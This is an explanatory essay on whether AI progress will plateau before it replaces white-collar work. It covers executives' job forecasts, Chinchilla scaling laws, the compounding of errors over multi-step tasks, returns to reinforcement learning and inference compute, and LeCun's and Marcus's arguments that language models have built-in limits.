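# Whether AI progress will plateau before it replaces white-collar work

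## What a plateau would mean, and which jobs are at stake

White-collar work is paid work that people do mainly with information, at a desk or computer, such as accounting, law, programming, administration and analysis. AI models can now do a good part of it, and AI developers, economists and investors disagree about what comes next. Some expect AI to take over most office work within years. Others expect a plateau first, meaning a lasting fall in the rate at which frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) become more capable, whatever the cause.

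Much of the urgency comes from one forecast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a May 28, 2025 interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). In a US labor force of about 170 million, even the low end of the forecast would mean about ten million more people out of work.

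Amodei's position has since changed. By Lichtenberg's account, it hardened in January 2026, when Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and softened in May, when he suggested that people whose jobs are 90% automated will simply do far more of the other 10%. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. By the autumn his main subject was the speed of AI progress. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and asked the industry to slow down. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. The jobs warning was also repeated on November 25, when Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment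 Crisis Within Five Years*, again gave it a five-year horizon, but referred to "some" entry-level jobs where Axios had reported half. The forecast should be judged against the original deadline of May 2030, because it could never be proved wrong if the five years restarted each time it was repeated.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has become more relaxed about job losses. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters story from May, reports that Altman told a bank's conference in Sydney that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than expected, and that he was "delighted to be wrong." Fore's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (2026) reports that in October he still expected AI to handle "wide swaths" of today's jobs entirely, though more slowly than many people think. The two men both expect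 AI to do the work, and they differ mostly on how fast that will happen and how much harm it will do.

Both also have something to sell. Talk of replacement advertises their products, and OpenAI was preparing a stock-market listing when Altman reassured the bankers. But Altman also said in Sydney that OpenAI's technological predictions had been roughly right and its social and economic ones pretty wrong. That remark deserves to be taken seriously, and other cases fit it. According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025 that AI would probably work as a sort of mid-level engineer within the year. By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, but US unemployment was still low. So far these executives have been better at predicting what models would do than what employers would do.

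The number of jobs at stake depends on which jobs count as white-collar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no total for "white-collar" work. In its household survey, management, professional and related occupations have made up a little over two-fifths of US employment in the mid-2020s, and sales and office occupations a little under one-fifth. Together they account for about three in five workers, but this overstates white-collar employment because the first group includes nurses and schoolteachers and the second includes supermarket cashiers. The Bureau also doesn't count the entry-level white-collar jobs Amodei was referring to, so nobody can say exactly how many jobs "half" of them would be.

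### How companies build and use a frontier model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through it. At each step the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and a program measures the error and shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. After trillions of such predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much of the reasoning that people put into writing. Scaling pretraining means using a bigger model, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation). As these grow, the error falls smoothly, following a fitted formula called a scaling law.

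The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic test, a human, or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. To scale this stage, developers add more tasks, more attempts at each task, and longer attempts. It works most easily on verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests. A legal memo or a hiring decision has no such check, so more reinforcement learning may improve AI's programming well before it improves AI's performance on other office work. It is unclear how far the older lessons about scaling apply to this stage, a question Amodei discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

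Inference compute is the calculation a model does while it is answering or working. The numbers inside the model stay fixed, and the user pays for more thinking. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or produce several solutions and pick one. It can also work as an agent, using tools such as a browser to carry out a task over many steps, for hours if needed and alongside other agents. A developer pays for the two training stages once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but inference adds a cost to every piece of work, and employers compare that cost with a wage. If an agent needs $500 of compute to do what a clerk does for $200, the clerk's job is safe for now, however good the agent's work is.

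Anyone who says that scaling has stopped therefore has to say at which stage. Gains from pretraining could flatten while gains from the other two stages continued, and better methods can get more out of the same compute at any stage. Optimists extrapolate across the whole process. Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws and concludes that if the trend continues for another one or two years, it would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The dispute is over whether it will continue.

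### Four ways progress could stop mattering for jobs

Sceptics who predict a plateau often conflate several kinds, which would differ in cause, duration and the evidence they would leave.

A technical ceiling is a limit at which more computing, data and effort no longer make the current kind of model much better. The sign would be a model that scores barely higher than its predecessor despite being trained with several times the compute. The tests would need to leave room for improvement, because scores on a test where models already reach 98% will level off even if the models keep getting better. One such result might come from a botched training run, but the same result from several developers would be hard to explain that way. The ceiling would last until somebody found a different method, which could take a year or a generation.

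A plateau can come from a shortage of inputs, such as chips, electricity, usable data or research effort. Each extra unit of compute would still buy about as much improvement as before, but total compute would stop growing, for example because finished data centers stood idle waiting for a grid connection. This kind of plateau could be long because factories and power stations take years to build, but money and time can end it.

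Funding could also collapse while the technology was working and chips were plentiful. Developers spend far ahead of their profits, and how they will ever make money was a topic on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If investors lost patience, the boom would turn out to have been a bubble, meaning that later profits failed to justify the investment and share prices. The sign to look for is large technology companies cutting their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) in a year when their newest models were still clearly better than the last ones. Existing models would survive a crash, and anyone who could cover their running costs could keep using them to replace people.

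Slow adoption differs from a plateau because the models keep improving. Scores on realistic office tasks rise each year, while the share of work that firms hand to AI hardly changes. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, argues in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) that adoption already lags behind what the models can do, and that most occupations will probably feel the effects gradually. One reason is the fixed cost of putting AI into a business, which a large firm can spread over far more work than a small one can. If employers are using only part of what today's models can do, jobs would continue to change for years after a complete halt in AI progress.

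These causes can trigger one another. Slow adoption holds down revenue, weak revenue frightens investors, and without investors nobody orders the next round of chips. Someone who saw only that the models had stopped improving might well conclude that the technology had reached its limit. The best way to identify the cause is to look at the order of events. The industry might also choose to slow down. Amodei now wants legislation that sets speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. If governments agreed, capabilities would improve more slowly for reasons unrelated to the limits of the technology.

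### Tasks, jobs and employment

Even if AI progress does not plateau, white-collar jobs will not necessarily disappear. Doing a task, doing a whole job, and removing that job from the economy are three thresholds, each much higher than the last.

AI crosses the first threshold when it does a piece of work well enough and cheaply enough. A job is a bundle of such pieces. *Anthropic又发文*, 鲍's Chinese press account of an economic model that Anthropic released in September 2026, repeats the company's example of a nurse. AI can record vital signs and order supplies by itself, and it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and plan shifts, but it cannot bathe a patient. New tasks also appear, such as reviewing the AI's own triage decisions. Office jobs also include tasks that are hard to hand over to AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the US Labor Department's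 catalog for which Claude handles every task, as Lichtenberg reports. This finding is based on what people use one company's model for, so it may understate what AI could do. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study of 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, notes that a person may still be needed even where AI is capable, because customers want human contact or an institution needs someone to hold accountable.

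The third threshold depends on demand. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that still needs a person, and let *D* be the factor by which demand for the finished work grows once it gets cheaper. Employment in the occupation is then multiplied by *D* × *s*. In his softer remarks of May 2026, Amodei described the case where *s* is 0.1, in which each worker can produce ten times as much and nobody loses a job if customers want ten times as much. If they want only three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear. If checking the AI's output takes up another tenth of the original working time, *s* doubles to 0.2, and demand has to grow only fivefold to keep everyone employed. People can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about jobs because they guess different values of *D*.

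Economists call the optimistic version the Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. History mostly supports it. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But those professions had decades to grow, and Amodei conceded in the same interview that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. Fortune (2026) considered this the weak point of the argument, because markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain. Its example is the cash machine, which did not eliminate bank tellers at once, though their numbers fell sharply over two decades. Amodei's second objection seems more serious. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people moved to work that needed other skills, but a technology that copies human thinking broadly could do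 the new jobs too.

The three thresholds lie closest together for entry-level work. Junior staff tend to get the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, such as a first-year lawyer's document review. Employers can also cut these jobs without dismissing anyone. In Axios's sequence, firms first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and only later replace current staff. The early damage would therefore show up in the hiring of young people well before it reached the unemployment rate. McCrory sees no general rise in unemployment from AI but sees weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, those in which current AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks.

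### What each kind of evidence can show

No single measurement links a model's error rate to employment. Scaling laws, the most exact evidence available, describe how prediction error falls as compute grows, but they don't give the error at which a model becomes a competent accountant. Arguments about architecture can identify a design's weaknesses, but it is harder to show that engineers will find no way around them. Capability trends are better for detecting a plateau, whatever its cause, provided the tests are still hard enough to register improvement, but they reveal little about the cause. Hallucination rates measure how often models present false statements as fact. They affect how much checking people must do, and therefore the *s* in the arithmetic above.

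Tests on paid office work come closest to measuring the first threshold, because they are judged by whether a client would accept the result. But they usually give the model a well-defined project, and much of a real job is working out what the project is. Figures on chips, power and company accounts can give early signs of a shortage or a crash, but they don't show whether the next model would have been any good. Workplace trials and employment records are the only direct evidence about jobs, but they are also the slowest to arrive. A trial published in late 2026 probably tested models from 2025. Employment records are also hard to interpret, since a fall in hiring may have more to do with interest rates than with AI. Forecasts can combine all of this evidence, but they also carry over its errors, and they are sometimes made by people who run AI companies.

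## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

The scaling law that comes up most often in this debate is from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. *D* is the number of tokens in the training data (not the demand factor from the previous section). A/N^a is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error from limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss, which shrinks as *N* and *D* grow, at rates set by the exponents *a* and *b*. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would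 have, because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind tested the law with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). For Chinchilla, the model-size term, A/N^a, is about 0.083, and the data term, B/D^b, is about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94, the same uncertainty as a choice between about seven equally likely tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so raising N and D tenfold each takes 100 times the compute.

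| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Model-size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123, and the next lowers it by only 0.061. Returns diminish steeply, but the formula has no point before perfect prediction at which improvement stops. Each hundredfold increase removes about half of the remaining reducible loss, and the only limit is the loss a perfect predictor of text would have.

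The study mainly recommended increasing model size and training data together. Developers had been building ever larger models but training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, using the same amount of compute. The resulting rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for the cost of training. Developers often train a small model on far more data than the ratio suggests because a small model is cheaper to run. So a new model no bigger than the last one doesn't mean that scaling has stopped.

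*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised the constants after reconstructing the data from one of the original charts and finding that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit has E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With these numbers, the tenfold step in size and data cuts the reducible loss by 56%, slightly more than before. But because the floor is higher, Chinchilla had only 0.157 of reducible loss left, compared with 0.247 under the original constants. The estimate of how much was left to gain is therefore more than a third lower, even though both fits use much the same training runs.

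*Skaling* (2026) reports that the data only loosely determine the formula's floor, *E*, and that this causes much of the formula's error on larger models. A fitting method that leaves *E* out cut the error of the furthest extrapolations from 2.46% to 0.79% on one set of training runs, and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. *E* is therefore not a reliable estimate of a technical ceiling. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened. The last row of the table describes a model 100 times larger than Chinchilla and about 400 times larger than any that DeepMind used to fit the formula, so it shows the general direction and rough rate of improvement at best.

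### From prediction error to finished work

Employers don't pay for low loss. They pay for finished tasks, and most tasks take many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one mistake ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability p^n, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

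A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single questions, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Critics of language models usually cite this arithmetic as proof that errors must compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

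The researchers also gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, the best model in this part of the study, with 32 billion parameters, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, though a single-step test would have shown almost no difference between them.

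The independence assumption did not hold, however. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained their own errors. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting wrong answers in that record. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were unaffected. When asked for the whole sum in one turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Those models are now more than a year old. The task is also artificial, and as Sinha and colleagues say, doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

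However, improving accuracy through pretraining takes a lot of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, derives how a task's error rate should depend on training compute. If the task needs *T* tokens and the reducible loss per token is *L*, the error rate is roughly L × T when it is small, so halving the errors means halving the reducible loss. With DeepMind's constants, this takes about 90 times the compute, in line with the worked example above. Since the length of task a model can do is inversely proportional to the error rate, 90 times the compute only doubles that length. Getting from 99% to 99.9% accuracy by pretraining alone would take about three million times the compute.

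Progress has been much faster than that. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that effective compute, which includes spending and improvements in chips and algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the reasoning above implies that the tasks models can complete should get about 1.4 times longer each year. The research organization METR found that they get about 3.3 times longer each year, doubling every seven months. Both figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. The most likely explanation is that errors on tasks can fall much faster than errors in predicting text, because reinforcement learning trains models directly on completing tasks and longer thinking lets them catch their own mistakes.

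Success half the time is also a low standard for office work. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but for a 99% chance the task can be only about 10 steps long. A firm can accept a 50% success rate only if it checks all the work. The 10-step figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors at each step are independent. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

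Some failures come from outside the model. Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, describe an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a supplier to verifying delivery. If problems such as stale stock lists and timeouts spoil one step in ten, the agent completes all six steps only 53% of the time, however good the model is. Their assumption of no retries is harsh, because a competent agent would reload a page that timed out, but even a better model can't correct errors in a supplier's database.

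### Tests that run out of room

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute as an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%. As the curve flattens, ten times more compute raises scores by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI.

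The fit is weak. Shukla anchored the curve to just two models, and two points cannot establish where an S-shaped curve levels off. The essay also takes 0.34 as the exponent on compute, when in the DeepMind formula 0.34 is the exponent on model size. The exponent on compute that follows from DeepMind's constants is about 0.15, far outside Shukla's margin of 0.08 either way. (A smaller exponent means lower returns, so this mistake does not favor Shukla's conclusion.)

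The more serious objection is that scores on any test with a maximum of 100% must flatten as models approach it. Yet a five-point rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers and, by the step arithmetic, doubles the length of a feasible task from about 7 steps to about 14. On Shukla's own curve, that rise requires 5.6 times the compute, far less than the 90-fold increase calculated above. Shukla concedes that MMLU-Pro is an imperfect proxy and expects further gains from longer thinking, better architectures and better training after the pretraining stage. The essay's argument therefore covers only one way of improving models and does not predict a general plateau.

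Fogelson and colleagues generalize the objection. They compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed and who gains only from better chips and methods. They prove that the gap between the two developers' models eventually closes on any bounded measure, such as a percentage score, because both approach the same limit. On most unbounded measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap never closes. The same two models can therefore look nearly equal on one chart and far apart on another. In chess, an engine on a cheap phone now beats the world champion, so extra compute doesn't raise its win rate against humans, though engines continue to improve against each other.

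Which measure matters depends on the job. If a clerk matches invoices to orders and the firm is content with 99.5% accuracy, a model that reaches that level can do the work even if it never improves again, and further improvement would add little. For managing a project over several months, a model's usefulness grows with the length of task it can handle, and one that plateaued at day-long tasks would not replace the manager. Sceptics who point to flattening test scores need to show that the work they have in mind is like the project manager's, and that models plateaued before they could do it.

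Some limits do show up in the data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six tests for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, nearly all of which anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones. It held on four tests, including MMLU-Pro, where several months of better training methods had hardly raised the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The limit kept rising on difficult mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

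The contrast is clearest for small models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test over the whole period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This is probably because a small model can learn to reason better but lacks the capacity to store more facts. These ceilings are for a fixed amount of pretraining, and more compute raises them. They matter less for office work than they might seem to, because an agent can look up a tax rule it has not memorized. Still, the ceilings suggest that if pretraining stalled, broad knowledge would stall before mathematics did.

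### Returns to reinforcement learning

Pretraining has a decade of scaling laws behind it, and reinforcement learning has little more than a year of them. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI calculation) on the first large systematic study. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

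pass rate = R + (M − R)/(1 + (H/C)^k)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R* the pass rate before that training, *M* the ceiling on the pass rate, *H* the compute that produces half the total gain, and *k* the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, and *k* is 1. It solves 50% of the problems when C = H, 75% with ten times as much compute, and 79% with a hundred times as much. Beyond that, more compute can add at most about one percentage point for that model and training method.

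A ceiling of this sort is hard to find in practice, though it looks like the sceptics' best evidence. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs can't reveal where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fitted its runs about as well as the S-curve. Both formulas predicted results less well for coding and planning than for mathematics, and they were reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, far short of the thousandfold increases under debate.

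The best-known case that returns to scaling reinforcement learning are poor is Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), which compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times more inference compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so by extrapolation going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Training data for o3, the next model, showed roughly the same pattern. One reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little to learn from. A long attempt at a problem may end in a single pass or fail, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Ord estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute.

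Ord argues that scaling reinforcement learning seemed cheap only because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, the total training cost is 1.01 times that of pretraining alone. Three successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise that multiple to 1.1, 2 and then 11, and each one after that multiplies the total cost by about ten. Ord judged that with Grok 4, in July 2025, xAI was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that other developers were not far behind. He expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" after one more tenfold increase.

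The cost arithmetic is sound, but the rate of return is less certain. It comes mostly from one company's charts, which had no numbers on their compute axes, and from a competition score that cannot go above 100%. It also reflects the methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods would change it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that performance after long reinforcement learning closely followed the model's pretraining loss. The estimated performance ceiling did too, but the researchers could fit it only for a tiny model of 20 million parameters. If this holds for frontier models, better pretraining would raise the return on reinforcement learning, and a stall in pretraining would hold back reinforcement learning as well.

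Ord made his forecast more specific in February 2026. He guessed that there was room for about ten times more reinforcement learning before it matched pretraining, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027 on, with compute becoming perhaps half as important to progress as it had been. Amodei's report that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer goes against the mild prediction for 2026, but the main prediction, for 2027 onward, can't be tested yet. Ord also warned that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that are easy to check and that the industry cares about, so test scores may overstate progress on everything else. Because many white-collar tasks can't be checked automatically, this limitation may matter more for white-collar work than the cost of compute.

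### Paying for longer thinking

Many of the gains that people credit to reinforcement learning came from longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated the two effects separately for an early reasoning model on a set of difficult mathematics problems. With the length of its reasoning held fixed, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points. Letting it reason up to 30 times longer added another 28 points. The two effects are hard to separate entirely, because the model could not have made good use of the extra length without the training. But the longer reasoning makes every task up to 30 times as expensive to run.

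Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. A model can instead make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time. This helps only if something can recognize the right answer, such as a test suite for code. Without such a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer, but Sinha and colleagues found that this barely helped on their long sums.

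Researchers disagree about how much rising inference costs matter. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies to Ord that costs can rise because agents take on larger tasks or because they use more compute on tasks of the same size. Suppose an agent uses $5 of compute on a job that takes a person an hour, and next year's agent uses $50 on a job that takes ten hours. Both the compute cost and the wage it replaces have risen tenfold, so the agent is as competitive as before. If next year's agent instead needs $50 for the same one-hour job, the gain has come from inference scaling, and a few more such gains would make the person cheaper. Redwood's distinction is the right one for judging whether AI will replace workers. Ord suspects that agents' costs are growing faster than the length of their tasks, but says he found only weak evidence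 of a noisy trend.

High costs also rule out some uses of AI but not others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a $100,000 query could be worth its price if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Hardly any office task is worth that much. Expensive queries could therefore produce major research results while having little effect on office work such as payroll, until queries of the same quality become cheap.

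## Arguments that language models have built-in limits

Scaling laws describe how quickly language models improve, but not whether there are things these models can never do. Critics have proposed several such limits. Even a real limit would matter for white-collar jobs only if it ruled out something that office work requires, and several of these do not.

### Mistakes that build up

Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award who left Meta to found AMI Labs, made the best-known argument. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun applied the previous section's arithmetic about steps to single tokens. If each token has some chance of making the answer permanently wrong, a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, which includes the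 condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun concluded that nobody could make such models factual or controllable.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the chance of an error is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

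The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. If it can't recover, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. If it instead has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the mistake, it will be on course about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), however long the task is. Miranda proposes checking which of these two patterns real systems follow, but gives no results. The essay *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model thinking aloud can write down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the answer gets longer. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues fits this, since planted mistakes did not affect models that had learned to think before answering.

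Much stronger evidence came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The proof is 17.4 million lines long. By LeCun's formula, a model would need to make fewer than one error in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing it without a mistake. No model is close to that accurate, but it doesn't need to be, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try others.

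LeCun's preferred alternative, an energy-based model, gives a whole answer a single score, so it doesn't build the answer on early steps that may be wrong. But turning those scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, which *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes as intractable. Miranda suggests that if errors turn out to be recoverable, it is more useful to compare language models with and without a checker.

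Compounding errors therefore make office work harder to automate, but they don't set a limit on what models can do. They do the most harm when nobody notices a mistake, as when an agent misreads a client's instructions and builds a week's work on the misreading, or when the mistake can't be undone, as when it pays the wrong supplier. Ding and Wang add that retries reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because each one uses up part of a limited budget.

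LeCun has not changed his conclusion, but he now supports it differently. In July 2026 he still considered language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Seoul in October he conceded that they do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026). He said the next breakthrough will come from "world models", systems that learn physical cause and effect and can predict the results of their actions. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace drivers or plumbers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will replace desk workers.

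### Problems that become too complex

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks match patterns in their training data instead of learning general rules. If so, the networks should do well on problems like those they have seen and fail as problems get larger or less familiar.

*Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023), became the standard evidence for built-in limits. OpenAI's GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. After further training on multiplication, an older model was nearly perfect on the sizes it was trained on but still failed on larger ones. A person who had learned the method taught in schools would be slower with longer numbers, but their accuracy would not fall so sharply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were combining pieces of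 calculations from their training data.

Apple researchers made a similar case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), using puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point their reasoning got shorter instead of longer. Giving them the solution method did not help.

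Alex Lawsen replied within days that the design of the tests had produced much of the collapse. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. The fifteen-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out, yet the models could write a short program that printed every move. Lawsen was right about the river crossings. The lack of room explains less, because models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted. But a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would still finish only 36% of ten-disk puzzles, so a steep fall doesn't require a special failure of reasoning. This would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since their trouble would have been in carrying it out.

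François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, long described language models as stores of memorized patterns. He partly changed his mind after OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the first version of his test in December 2024, calling it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In 2025 he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from about ten years away to about five.

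Marcus has changed his position less. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but credited much of it to Alpöge's months of guidance and to Lean, which works by explicit rules. He believes current AI could not have done it alone. This is consistent with his long-standing view that neural networks need to be combined with rule-based software. But that view now implies much less of a limit in practice, because developers already sell the combination. Employers don't care whether a model can multiply four-digit numbers unaided if it can use a spreadsheet. Complexity would limit a model's office work only where no tool can handle the difficult part, for example when a contract contains an unusual clause that changes the meaning of six others.

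### Ideas that nobody has had before

Another argument holds that a model trained on human writing can rearrange human concepts but cannot form new ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level, contains the most careful statement of this argument, the "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposed the hypothesis. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them, whereas language models receive those concepts ready-made, as words. Lerchner assumes that calculation alone cannot produce a basic new concept, because a being with experience must first connect physical reality to symbols.

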